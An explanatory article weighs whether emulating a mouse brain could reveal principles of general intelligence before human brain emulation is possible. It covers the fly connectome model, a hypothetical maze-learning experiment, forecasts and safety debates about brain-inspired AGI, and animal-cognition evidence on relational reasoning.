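# Could emulating animal brains such as the mouse's yield insights for AGI before human brains can be emulated?

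## What a brain emulation is, and why the mouse comes into it

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing the neurons and connections that cause it. Neurons are the cells that carry signals through a nervous system, mostly as brief electrical pulses called spikes, and synapses are the junctions through which one neuron acts on another. Nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of any animal's brain. A human brain emulation is probably a few decades away, according to a May 2026 article from the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle. Researchers are working towards it through smaller animals, of which the mouse is the largest.

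Some forecasters think a working copy of a mouse's brain could be enough to show engineers how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. They expect this to happen years before anyone can copy a human brain.

Whether they are right affects which trends a forecaster should watch. AGI forecasts usually extrapolate from machine learning, the method behind today's AI systems, in which a program adjusts its own parameters to fit data. If a mouse emulation would supply principles that machine learning lacks, forecasts should also include progress in microscopy and brain mapping, which would matter most if machine learning stalls. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, starts from Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that the present growth in computing power cannot last, so AGI will probably come either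 this decade or a good deal later. Koene sees emulation as a hedge in case it comes later.

The same expectation worries people who think AGI is dangerous. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a finished human emulation would greatly help humanity, but that a research programme that solved anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems would mainly give AI developers new capabilities. A mouse emulation would fall in that range.

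### Copying behaviour and copying causes

The usual definitions of simulation and emulation come from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts them, and is the first survey of the field on that scale since the roadmap. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, but may work differently inside. An emulation gives the same outputs because it implements the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail.

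Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. It can pick up the writer's style and opinions and continue the diary convincingly. But a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it, and many different brains could have written the same pages. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

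Large language models in general are in the same position. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) explains that they start with random parameters, predict the next word of a text, and adjust the parameters whenever the prediction is wrong. This procedure doesn't use any information about how a brain is wired. Schons, who led the work on the 2025 survey, told the Allen Institute that language models are in a sense "brain simulators" because they replicate some human behaviour without the architecture that produces it in humans.

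This difference is why people hope emulation will yield insight. Researchers can build a good imitation without learning how the brain does the job. A faithful emulation would at least contain the mechanism, which they could pause, alter and run again, though they might still not understand it.

A simulation can be biologically detailed without being an emulation. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, run on the Fugaku supercomputer, with 9 million biophysically modelled neurons and 26 billion synapses. But nobody yet has a mouse's connectome, a map of the neurons in its brain and the synapses that connect them, so the model's wiring cannot be a copy of any actual mouse's.

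Researchers haven't settled how much detail an emulation needs. Besides neurons and synapses, it may also need to include things such as glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond). On the survey's companion site, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues say a minimal emulation needs nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, diverse cell types, at least a simple one-point model of each neuron, and a time resolution fine enough to capture spikes.

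That minimum list does not include plasticity, the changes in synapses and neurons by which a brain learns and remembers. Schons uses a stricter standard that requires plasticity, along with interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. An emulation could meet the minimum and still be unable to learn anything new, and learning is much of what an AGI developer would hope to take from a brain. A model that leaves out a process such as plasticity, or covers only some brain regions, is a partial emulation.

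### What it takes to build one

Building an emulation requires recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and combining the two in a model that has a body and surroundings.

Researchers record neural activity in the living animal. They can give neurons a fluorescent indicator that brightens as calcium inside the cell rises, and film thousands of cells at once through a microscope. This method is usually too slow to catch single spikes. Electrodes can catch them, but only from hundreds to a few thousand neurons at a time. Researchers can also test cause and effect with optogenetics, which switches chosen neurons on or off with light. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet captured every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm.

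Technicians map a brain after the animal has died. They fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, normally with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its errors. Complete maps exist for a roundworm and the fruit fly. An electron microscope shows which neurons connect but very little of the molecular machinery that determines how strongly one neuron affects the next. The modeller therefore needs recordings of neural activity to fill in the missing values, and more recordings to check the result.

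A model of the fruit fly brain by Philip Shiu, a co-author of the survey, and his colleagues illustrates the last step. They took the fly connectome, with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and treated each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. They used predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter to determine whether it excites or inhibits its targets. The only number left to fit was the strength of a single synapse, which they applied to the entire brain. They set it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons drove a motor neuron of the fly's feeding organ at about 80% of its maximum rate. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results on feeding and grooming. That agreement is impressive for a model with one free parameter, but it concerns only two well-studied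 circuits. The model also has no body and leaves out most neuromodulation, and its neurons are silent until stimulated.

A body matters because a brain's outputs change its next inputs. When a mouse turns its head, for example, its view changes. Modellers can reproduce this feedback by giving the emulation a simulated body in a simulated environment, then compare its movements with the real animal's.

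### Where the mouse stands

Zanichelli and colleagues organise their survey around four animals and humans. The first two columns of figures below come from the survey, and the last is calculated by division.

| Organism | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) | Human neurons for each of the animal's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 0.002 (whole body) | about 290 million |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | 0.08 | about 860,000 |
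| Fruit fly (adult) | 130,000–140,000 | 0.04 | about 600,000 |
| Mouse | 63–70 million | 420–460 | about 1,200 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1.0–1.4 million | 1 |

If a mouse has 70 million neurons, a human, with 86 billion, has roughly 1,200 times as many. The mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as the fly, so it sits near the midpoint between fly and human on a logarithmic scale.

The gap between mouse and human is larger by other measures. The human brain has roughly 3,000 times the volume of the mouse brain, and a microscope would have to image all of it. The neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, has about 8.6 million neurons in a mouse and about 16 billion in a human, a factor of about 1,900. In both species, most neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

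The argument concerns mice rather than flies mainly because mice have a neocortex. None of the other three animals has one, and in humans the same structure handles much of perception, planning and language. Mice also show behavior that looks relevant to general intelligence. They find their way through complicated spaces, learn associations, adjust when circumstances change and live in social hierarchies. Even genetically identical mice develop stable differences in temperament.

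IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, has already funded one attempt to learn from this tissue, a project called Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), whose consortium dates from 2016. According to BrainFacts' *Teasing Out the Mysteries of the Brain to Enhance Artificial Intelligence*, the project aimed to transform machine learning with cues from how the brain processes information. David Markowitz, the programme manager, gave the example of a person who sees one Segway and recognises the next, which algorithms of the time could not do. The consortium later mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of the mouse's brain.

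Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that mice are "not miniature humans". They give eyesight as an example, since humans rely heavily on vision and a mouse would count as legally blind. Corresponding parts of the cortex may well differ in how much each species relies on them.

### Four conditions

For a mouse emulation to yield insights for AGI before human brains can be emulated, four things have to hold:

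1. **A mouse emulation comes well before a human one.** "Well before" means with enough time for people to study the mouse and use what they find. The 1,200-fold difference in neurons makes a long interval plausible but does not guarantee it. Zanichelli and colleagues think that success with the mouse would probably trigger massive investment in a human emulation, which would shorten the wait.

2. **Making or running it yields understanding.** On the argument in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, any serious emulation project would have to work out the brain's learning algorithms along the way. The opposing view is that a team could copy a brain piece by piece without working out what the pieces do. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* links that view, tentatively, with the researcher known as Davidad and the economist Robin Hanson.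 If they are right, insight would have to come from experiments on the finished copy.

3. **That understanding carries over to human-level intelligence.** Nobody needs the mouse's exact circuitry for this. Brain-inspired AGI, as *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* uses the term, copies a brain's high-level algorithms and ignores low-level details such as spikes. What matters is whether a mouse brain runs the algorithms that make humans generally intelligent.

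4. **It comes before AGI arrives by another route.** The obvious rival is machine learning. An insight can also come too late in a weaker sense, if AI developers have already found the same principle for themselves.

All four conditions have to hold, so even moderate doubts about each can make the whole unlikely. For example, if each had a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones did, the chance of all four would be about 24%. But a partial emulation might reveal a useful learning rule long before anyone emulates a whole mouse brain, and counting that as success would make the first and last conditions easier to meet.

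People who accept all four conditions expect a mouse emulation to reveal the principles of general intelligence, which engineers could then scale up into AGI while a human emulation was still years away. Others doubt that lessons from a mouse would carry over to AGI. They think human thought differs in kind from animal thought, especially in relational reasoning (reasoning about how things relate, regardless of what they look like), and that a mouse therefore lacks the abilities that matter most. A third group expects the insight to come too late or add little. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* goes further, arguing that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work and that the technology would mature in time to matter only under a global moratorium on AI.

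## The case that a mouse emulation would show how general intelligence works

The argument that a mouse emulation would lead to AGI has five premises:

1. Mice and humans have the same main brain structures, including a neocortex.
2. A mouse already has the core of general intelligence. It learns from a few trials, finds its way around, plans, and pursues goals in places it has never been before.
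3. In an emulation, researchers can read every variable, remove any part and replay any moment, so they can find out how the mouse does these things.
4. They can state what they find as general principles and write those into a program, without copying the mouse's cells.
5. A larger system built on the same principles would reach human-level intelligence.

If all five hold, engineers could build AGI without ever scanning a human brain.

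Only the third premise concerns emulation. Someone could accept that mice have the core of general intelligence and still think that experiments on living mice would reveal it as well as an emulation would. The fifth premise is probably the most contested, because people who think human thought differs in kind from animal thought reject it.

The choice of the mouse is partly a guess. The complete map of the fruit fly's brain hasn't led to any major advance in AI, but on this view a full understanding of a chimpanzee's brain would surely be enough to build AGI, since it is so similar to a human's. The brain that engineers need would therefore lie somewhere between the two, and a small mammal seems a reasonable bet. The boldest version of the forecast puts AGI within two years of the first complete map of a mammal's brain. But the fly's map may have yielded little because maps alone explain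 little, rather than because flies are too simple, in which case a mouse's map would yield little too.

Perhaps the shortest statement of the argument is a comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* led by the researcher Katja Grace. The commenter wrote, without offering evidence, that simulating a brain with a small neocortex is enough to "steal the technology", because the human brain only has more of the same. Most of the longer works cited for the argument support only some of its premises, and several are not about animals.

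### What a mouse can already do

Zador, Richards and 25 other neuroscientists and AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, argue in detail for the second premise in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In their view, the basic ingredients of intelligence are adaptability, flexibility and the ability to generalize from a few observations. All of these exist in some form in the circuits that link sensing to movement, which have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract thought is much more recent. They quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called it "a new trick" that works only because much older and mostly unconscious knowledge supports it.

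They argue that rats, mice and monkeys can therefore serve as practical experimental models of natural intelligence. If AI matched these animals' perception and movement, the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be "considerably smaller". This claim is weaker than the fifth premise, since a considerably smaller step could still be hard.

Zador and colleagues propose to measure progress with an "embodied Turing test". In Turing's test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The embodied version compares how an artificial animal and a real one deal with the physical world. Each species would have its own test, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Researchers would start with worms and work up through flies, fish and rodents to primates, mostly using virtual animals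 in virtual surroundings. The tests at each stage would also check whether the artificial animal can keep learning throughout its life and apply what it has learned to new problems.

An artificial mouse could pass this test without being an emulation, because the judges would look only at behaviour. Zador and colleagues want neuroscience to supply the design principles, by whatever method works. Besides flexible behaviour, they hope to learn how brains use so little energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while training the language model GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a brain for about 5,700 years.

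Their evidence that AI developers can learn from brains is mainly historical. The convolutional networks behind modern image recognition go back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual system of cats. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, drew on studies of how animals learn. These examples show that findings about brains can carry over to AI, but since both came from studying living animals, they don't show that anyone needs an emulation to get such findings. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, however, argues that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and attributes this to how little neuroscientists have worked out.

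The paper is also a call for funding, and some of its examples are out of date. In 2022, Zador and colleagues cited language models' poor reasoning as a sign that AI lacked foundations that animals have. Language models have since become much better at reasoning without anyone first building an artificial mouse. The examples about physical skill, such as fetching a chess set from a shelf and setting up the pieces, support the argument better.

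### What an emulation adds to a living mouse

Neuroscientists have long studied mice without discovering how general intelligence works. People who expect an emulation to change this cite the access it would give researchers. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons describes emulations as a tool for discovering computational solutions found in nature, so that people can use them elsewhere. He thinks emulations are useful for this because researchers can manipulate them as freely as any computer model, yet they are as realistic as a biological brain.

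Researchers already use less faithful models in this way. With the simulation of the mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, they can study how a seizure spreads or how brain waves shape attention. According to the Allen Institute, they could previously study such questions only in real brain tissue, one experiment at a time. They still have to check the model's results against real mice, but a faithful emulation would need less checking.

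Steven Byrnes, who wrote *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, writes in the comments on the case against emulation research that how an animal figures out something new matters much more than what it knows, since language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge.

### How a researcher would isolate the way a mouse learns a maze

Suppose a thirsty emulated mouse enters a virtual maze with water at the end of one corridor. By its tenth visit, it goes straight to the water. A researcher wants to know what changed in its brain, and by what rule. The emulation has to include plasticity, or the mouse could not learn the route.

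The researcher first finds out when the mouse learned the route. She saves the complete state of the brain before the first visit and after each later one. She makes copies of each saved state, switches off plasticity in the copies, and tests each copy many times. Nobody can do this with a living mouse, because it would learn from every test. If the copies saved after the sixth visit still choose corridors at random, while those saved after the seventh nearly always find the water, the mouse must have learned the route on the seventh visit.

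Next she looks for where the change happened. Millions of synapses will have changed during the seventh visit, most for reasons unrelated to the water. So she reruns the visit from the same saved state with the water removed, and discards the changes that occur in both runs. She copies the remaining changes into the brain as it was after the sixth visit. If that mouse now finds the water, these changes are enough to produce the memory. If reversing them leaves the trained mouse unable to find the water, the memory also depends on them.

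She can then narrow down the changes by halves. If they fall into 1,024 groups and only one holds the memory, ten rounds of halving will find it, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The search gets much harder if the brain stores the route twice, in two groups. Removing either group alone would then have no effect, and the two could be any of 523,776 possible pairs.

Knowing where the memory is doesn't tell her how the mouse formed it, so she needs some candidate rules. One possibility is that the mouse learns a value V for each place in the maze, which is higher the sooner water usually follows. Each time it moves from a place s to the next place s′, it updates the value of s:

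V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward the mouse receives on that step, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less, and α sets how fast the mouse learns. The part in square brackets is the error in the mouse's prediction. At a junction, the mouse heads for the place with the higher value.

Another possibility is that the mouse learns a map of which places lead to which, and searches it when it has to choose. Both rules would get it to the water, so the researcher can't tell which one it uses by watching it run the maze. To find out, the researcher blocks the usual corridor and leaves open a longer route that the mouse has already explored. A mouse with a map could take the detour at once, whereas one that had learned only values would need more visits, because the values along the old route would have to fall before it preferred the new one.

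She can also look inside the emulation. If the mouse uses values, some cells should track the prediction error, and scrambling their signal should stop the mouse from learning. If it uses a map, then while the mouse is still at the junction, she might see activity that represents the places ahead in sequence. Suppressing that activity should stop the mouse from finding detours but not from following the familiar route. The mouse might also use both rules, for different purposes.

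Finally, she writes the rule as a short program without spikes or cell types, and tests whether it learns new mazes in about as many visits as the emulation. She also tries it on a problem without corridors, such as finding the order in which to press levers. If the program does as well as the emulation, it has captured a principle that engineers could apply on a much larger scale. If it doesn't, something she left out matters, and she can put the details back one at a time until it works.

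An emulation would let her reject wrong explanations much faster than she could with living animals. But she would still have to think of the right explanation herself, and researchers disagree about whether this kind of access is enough to explain a brain. AI researchers already know both rules in this example, so to help build AGI, she would have to find something they don't know, such as how the mouse builds a usable map from so few visits.

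### Arguments about brain research in general

Several of the best-known works on this subject claim that research on brains would reveal how to build AGI before anyone could copy a human brain, but they don't single out the mouse.

The oldest of these arguments is in Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence* (1998). He argued that, given enough computing power, engineers could reach human-level AI by imitating the brain's basic principles "without necessarily modelling the brain in any biologically realistic way". They would need sensory input, the brain's structure at birth, and its learning rules, of which he thought there might be as few as two or three.

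Bostrom gave reasons to doubt that genes specify every human ability in detail. If they did, the structure would be hard to work out. The auditory cortex of newborn ferrets became sensitive to visual features when experimenters redirected visual signals to it. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille by touch. These findings suggest that the cortex is a fairly general learning device that becomes specialised through its inputs.

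Bostrom's estimates show why applying the brain's principles might take less computing power than copying the brain. To simulate every neuron individually, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, which comes to roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. Moravec's estimate for the whole brain, based on the retina, was only 10¹⁴. The lower figure depends on programmers knowing how to replace a group of 1,000 neurons with something more efficient that does the same job. Bostrom admitted that they might not know how to do this until someone had simulated a whole brain neuron by neuron.

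In the paper, Bostrom cited animals mainly as evidence that cortex is much the same across species, which supports the first premise. He also considered the objection that whales have larger cortices than humans but no language or abstract understanding. He replied that the difference might be simple, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. He thought it more likely that humans have extra structures, which may come from changes to just a few basic parameters. If so, a mouse emulation could supply most of the design, but engineers would have to find the human values of those parameters some other way.

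Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012, but they didn't. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for copying a human brain, reports an informal poll of experts (summarised in Grace's reading group). They guessed that an emulation would need at least the detail of a spiking neural network, and perhaps ion and transmitter concentrations as well. An engineer who wanted only the principles could hope to leave out most of that detail.

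*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts emulations of flies, small fish and bees before those of any mammal, so that researchers can learn which structures are essential by working with brains of fewer than a million neurons. Some of the insight that forecasters expect from a mouse emulation might therefore come earlier, from insects and fish.

In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that a highly faithful copy of a person would probably come after a cruder emulation with a distorted, only roughly human mind. Before even the cruder version arrived, he thought, emulation efforts would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI", meaning brain-inspired AI. He noted that people already know a few of the brain's principles, such as reinforcement learning and hierarchical perception, and suggested that perhaps only a few more remain to be discovered. The article is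 about copying human minds and doesn't mention animal emulations, but a mouse emulation would be an obvious place for a spillover to begin. Byrnes goes further in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* and expects somebody to build brain-like AGI before a human emulation is ready.

In Grace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a continuum between learning useful principles from brains and copying them in detail. He thought AI progress would probably speed up as people learned more from brains, which made emulation itself somewhat unlikely. But he could also imagine brain imaging and computing power improving enough for an emulation while neuroscientists still understood very little about the brain.

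Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why the two kinds of knowledge can come apart. He describes three routes to AGI:

- **De novo AGI**, in which programmers devise the algorithms themselves. It needs computing hardware and AI research.
- **Brain-inspired AGI**, which he calls neuromorphic. It needs hardware and neuroscience.
- **Whole brain emulation**, a copy of a particular person's brain. It also needs hardware and neuroscience, probably with more hardware, and Eth thinks it is unlikely without nanoscale probes that can study synapses in living tissue.

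He writes that brain-inspired AGI requires more conceptual understanding, while emulation requires more understanding of details. Finishing a mouse emulation would show that a team had the details right, but not that it understood the concepts, so the argument depends on experiments like the one with the maze to turn knowledge of the details into conceptual understanding.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* mainly argues that parts of the brain differ greatly in how hard they are to reach and model, so researchers will be able to emulate some parts long before all of them. The argument therefore does not need a finished emulation of anything, and the paper counts even an accurate long-term model of one neuron as a partial emulation. A team that could copy a whole brain could also copy a piece of cortex, which AI developers could train for their own purposes. Differences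 in size between species are only one of the many differences in difficulty the paper lists. It also mentions Flourish, a company reportedly with $500 million in funding, where a neuroscientist has spoken of collecting brain data to find "the core algorithm".

This version of the argument depends on a weaker claim about the mouse, but it applies to projects that aim to emulate a human brain. The author thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon.

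### Whether the insight would be welcome

Some people who find the forecast plausible hope it doesn't come true. According to Eth, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* ranks brain-inspired AGI as the least safe of the three routes.

In an article in The Conversation, Bostrom compares AI developers who borrow from biology to a student who copies a classmate's exam answers. He prefers a more mathematical approach because it would force developers to understand what they were building. Copying without understanding would be less of a worry if a mouse emulation showed how general intelligence works, since researchers would then understand the principles before they used them. But they could understand how a system learns and still not know what it would try to achieve.

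Eth draws the ranking as a J-shaped curve, with an AGI's similarity to the human brain along the bottom and its expected safety up the side. Expected safety falls at first because a more brain-like AGI is messier and harder to align (to make it pursue the aims that people choose for it). It then rises steeply as the AGI approaches a copy of a person, because an AGI that closely resembles a human brain also has human values such as compassion. AGI built on principles from a mouse would presumably sit near the bottom of the curve, since it would have much of a brain's messiness without a human's values.

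Eth proposes speeding up human emulation relative to brain-inspired AGI. He would promote nanoscale probes because he thinks emulation is very unlikely to succeed without them. If emulated people came first, they could think faster than other humans and might do a better job of making later AI safe. But he acknowledges that the probes would also help the neuroscience that brain-inspired AGI needs.

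Bostrom was less sure that emulation was worth promoting. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a later summary from the same reading group, he thought emulations would probably reduce the risk when human-level machines first arrived, but people would still face a second risky transition when more powerful AI followed. He found the case for promoting emulation stronger for someone who was pessimistic about controlling AI and not very worried about brain-inspired AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* also calls the safety case weak, because emulations aren't obviously more trustworthy than other AI.

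Byrnes thinks the answer depends on which part of the brain researchers learn about. He believes the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that this algorithm is the dangerous part. Human drives such as compassion come from what he calls the Steering Subsystem, which contains a few thousand distinct groups of neurons. He estimates in the comments that neuroscientists characterise about ten of these groups a year, so at that rate they would need centuries to finish. A connectome would help them choose which groups to study first, and what they learned could help people design an AGI with good motives. He expects a connectome to show little about the cortex that smaller studies haven't already found.

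The author replies that nobody can reliably tell such projects from harmful ones in advance. Many people have promised to advance safety a lot while advancing AI only a little, and funders who believed them have supported work that did more harm than good. Byrnes answers that past failures are a reason for suspicion but don't settle whether a particular project is a good idea. He suggests that the underlying disagreement is about how much sooner one would accept AGI arriving in exchange for progress on alignment.

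They do agree that a project aimed at a true human emulation would probably produce dangerous knowledge before it succeeded. They differ on mapping alone, about which the author is unsure. The MICrONS map of mouse cortex already exists, and if its quality is high, that is some reason to think another map would add little danger. But human cortex might differ enough from a mouse's to give AI developers new ideas.

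## The case that human thought differs in kind from animal thought

People who expect a mouse emulation to lead to AGI assume that a mouse has the core of general intelligence. Charles Darwin took a similar view in 1871, when he wrote that the minds of humans and the higher animals differ in degree and not in kind. If he was wrong, engineers could learn exactly how a mouse's brain works and still not know how people reason.

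In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that Darwin was wrong to think human and animal minds differ only in degree. They accept that human brains evolved gradually from those of other animals. Many animals notice relations they can perceive, for example that two stones look alike or that one is bigger than the other. But Penn and colleagues argue that only humans reason about relations by the roles that things play in them, whatever those things look like.

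A preschool child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. The bird and nest don't look like the dog and doghouse, but in both pairs the first lives in the second. To see this, the child has to compare one relation with another, which Penn and colleagues call reasoning about higher-order relations. They think people need this ability for language, logic, causal explanation and understanding other minds, though none of these depends on it alone.

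### A relational matching task

In the usual test, an animal sees a sample pair of identical shapes, AA, and then two more pairs, BB and CD. It gets a reward for picking BB, because the two shapes in BB are identical, like those in the sample. Neither BB nor CD contains the shape from the sample, so looking for a familiar shape won't help. On other trials the sample is a pair of different shapes, EF, and the animal should pick GH rather than JJ. Experimenters then switch to new shapes to check that the animal hasn't memorised the answers.

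Penn and colleagues point out that an animal could pass this test without comparing two relations, even though passing seems to show that it did. It could roughly estimate how varied the sample is, then pick whichever pair is about as varied. This takes no concept of sameness, and once the animal has its estimate, it can forget how the individual shapes were related.

Wasserman and colleagues found that a standard measure of variety, entropy, fits animals' choices well in a simpler task where they only judge whether the items in one display are the same or different. If a fraction pᵢ of the items are of type i, the entropy in bits is:

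H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0, sixteen different icons have an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4, and two different icons have an entropy of only 1. An animal that relies on variety should therefore find large displays easier than pairs, and both pigeons and baboons do. Most people instead sharply distinguish displays with no variety from displays with any.

In 2001, Fagot and colleagues looked for the same pattern in relational matching. They trained two baboons and two people with displays of sixteen icons, either all alike or all different. Both species learned the task and coped with new icons. Cutting the sample from sixteen icons to two made almost no difference to the people. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when the icons were different. We would expect this if the baboons were judging variety, because two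 identical icons still have an entropy of 0, and the entropy of two different icons is hard to tell from that.

The table gives results from *Darwin's mistake* and from the commentaries that the journal published with it.

| Subjects | Items in the sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pigeons | 16 | Passed |
| Baboons (2) | 16, then fewer | Passed with as few as 3 or 4; at chance on "different" trials with 2 |
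| Rhesus monkeys | 2 | None above chance after thousands of trials |
| Chimpanzees (5) | 2 | 4 passed, all with earlier symbol training; 1 failed |
| Orangutans (3) and a gorilla | 2 | All 4 passed, without symbol training |
| Children aged 3 | 2 | At chance, but much better when experimenters used a label |

Penn and colleagues think the apes who pass with two items may just be more sensitive to small differences in variety. They also cite a study by Bovet and Vauclair, in which baboons had already learned to judge whether two objects looked the same and to sort objects into food and non-food. When the experimenters changed the meaning of "same" to "both food or both non-food", the baboons needed an average of 14,576 more trials before they got 80% of new pairs right. Someone who understood sameness in general would have needed far fewer. Still, the baboons learned the new rule and applied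 it to objects they hadn't seen paired before.

Later researchers still raise the concern about variety. *Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* (2022) describes it as a weakness of matching tasks in general, which even bees can pass. The paper recommends spatial mapping tasks, in which an animal has to use an object's position in one layout to find its counterpart in another, and says earlier work on vertebrates avoided the problem this way.

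Crows can also match displays by number. In *Neurons in the Hippocampus of Crows Lack Responses to Non-spatial Abstract Categories* (2018), two crows saw up to five dots, waited a second, and had to respond when a display with the same number appeared. One crow was right 76.7% of the time and the other 77.2%. Number doesn't depend on what any single dot looks like, but each display still has only one number to match, so a crow could succeed without comparing relations.

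### Analogies, models and rankings

The best evidence that an animal can draw analogies comes from a chimpanzee called Sarah. In 1981, Gillan and colleagues reported that she could solve problems such as "padlock is to key as tin can is to can opener". She also solved analogies between geometric shapes, but later tests showed that she did this by counting how many features changed within each pair, so she treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and fill. Penn and colleagues note that nobody had replicated the padlock result, and that Sarah already knew the objects well.

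Kuhlmeier and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees can use a scale model. Seven chimpanzees watched an experimenter hide a miniature can of soda in a model one-seventh the size of a real room or enclosure, then looked for the real can. When only the first search counted, six of the seven did better than chance. But each hiding place resembled its miniature, so the chimpanzees could have matched objects by appearance. When all the hiding places looked identical, so that only position could help, two of the seven did better than chance. Even those two might have memorised which spot in the model matched which spot in the room, since the four spots never changed.

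Hooded crows have done better than simple reward learning would predict. Lazareva and colleagues taught eight crows to choose between coloured cards, rewarding A over B, B over C, and so on down to E. For some crows, a circle revealed after each choice got smaller from A to E, which gave them a clue to the order. The experimenters then gave all the crows much more practice at choosing D over E. Crows relying on past rewards should then have preferred D to B, but those that had seen the circles shrink chose B. Penn and colleagues agree that these crows had probably formed some kind of ordered line in memory, but doubt that they understood why the order held, since nobody had shown that crows can tell transitive relations ("bigger than") from non-transitive ones ("next to").

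Their argument about other minds is similar. If another bird watches a scrub jay hide food, the jay will later move it, especially if that bird is still around. A jay could do this by remembering who was present, without any idea of what the other bird knows. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton, who study these birds, reply that only jays that had stolen food before moved their own. Jays that had watched others hide food but never had the chance to steal it did not move theirs. They infer that a jay uses its own experience as a thief to predict what another bird will do.

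Each of these explanations is possible, but Penn and colleagues need a different shortcut to explain almost every experiment, and it is hard to say what result in an animal without language would convince them. However, animals usually did worse in the tests that ruled out a shortcut.

### Recursion

Linguists have proposed that a narrower ability, recursion, is unique to humans. A recursive procedure can apply to its own output. A speaker can put "the mouse slept" inside "Ann thinks that the mouse slept", put that inside "Bob doubts that Ann thinks that the mouse slept", and continue indefinitely. A finite set of words and rules can therefore produce an unlimited number of sentences.

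Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002), in *The Faculty of Language*, distinguish a broad language faculty, which includes hearing, vocal control and the concepts that sentences express, from a narrow one specific to language. They suggest that the narrow faculty contains only recursion and is the only part of language unique to humans. Jackendoff and Pinker (2005) quote a slightly broader wording, in which the narrow faculty also includes the links between recursive grammar and the systems for sound and meaning.

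If Hauser and colleagues are right, animals' concepts differ from ours in quantity rather than kind, so a mouse lacks only one well-defined operation, recursion. That would be fairly encouraging for mouse emulation, because programmers have used recursion for decades and wouldn't need to learn it from a brain. They might still need to find out how to combine it with a mouse's concepts.

But the hypothesis has drawn heavy criticism. Pinker and Jackendoff (2005) call it a very strong proposal, and Penn and colleagues cite them for the view that human language has other unique features besides recursion. Parker, in *Evolving the Narrow Language Faculty*, agrees about those features and adds that recursion is not unique to language or to humans, and that people may not need it to communicate. In a commentary on *Darwin's mistake*, Irene Pepperberg cites a 2006 experiment in which starlings showed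 recursive-style behaviour, though she acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to define recursion.

Penn and colleagues reject the hypothesis for a different reason. They think the kind of recursion found in human language probably is unique to humans, but so are some ways of thinking about causes, minds and social relations that aren't specifically linguistic. Hauser and colleagues themselves suggest that recursion first evolved for something other than communication. In that case, human thought had changed before language made use of it, and we can't tell from recursion what the change was.

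### The replies

Roger Thompson and Timothy Flemming probably give the best reply on relational matching. They describe rhesus monkeys that learned to judge whether the items in a display were the same or different. When the experimenters reduced the displays from six items to two, the monkeys did as well as before, and no worse on "different" trials than on "same" ones, so by then they can't have been relying mainly on variety. Yet the same monkeys failed relational matching. If estimating variety were enough to pass, monkeys that could tell same from different in a single pair should have passed. Thompson and Flemming conclude that the chimpanzees who pass are doing something more, and that the important boundary lies between monkeys and apes.

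This weakens the claim that only humans can compare relations. But if rhesus monkeys can't do it, mice very likely can't either.

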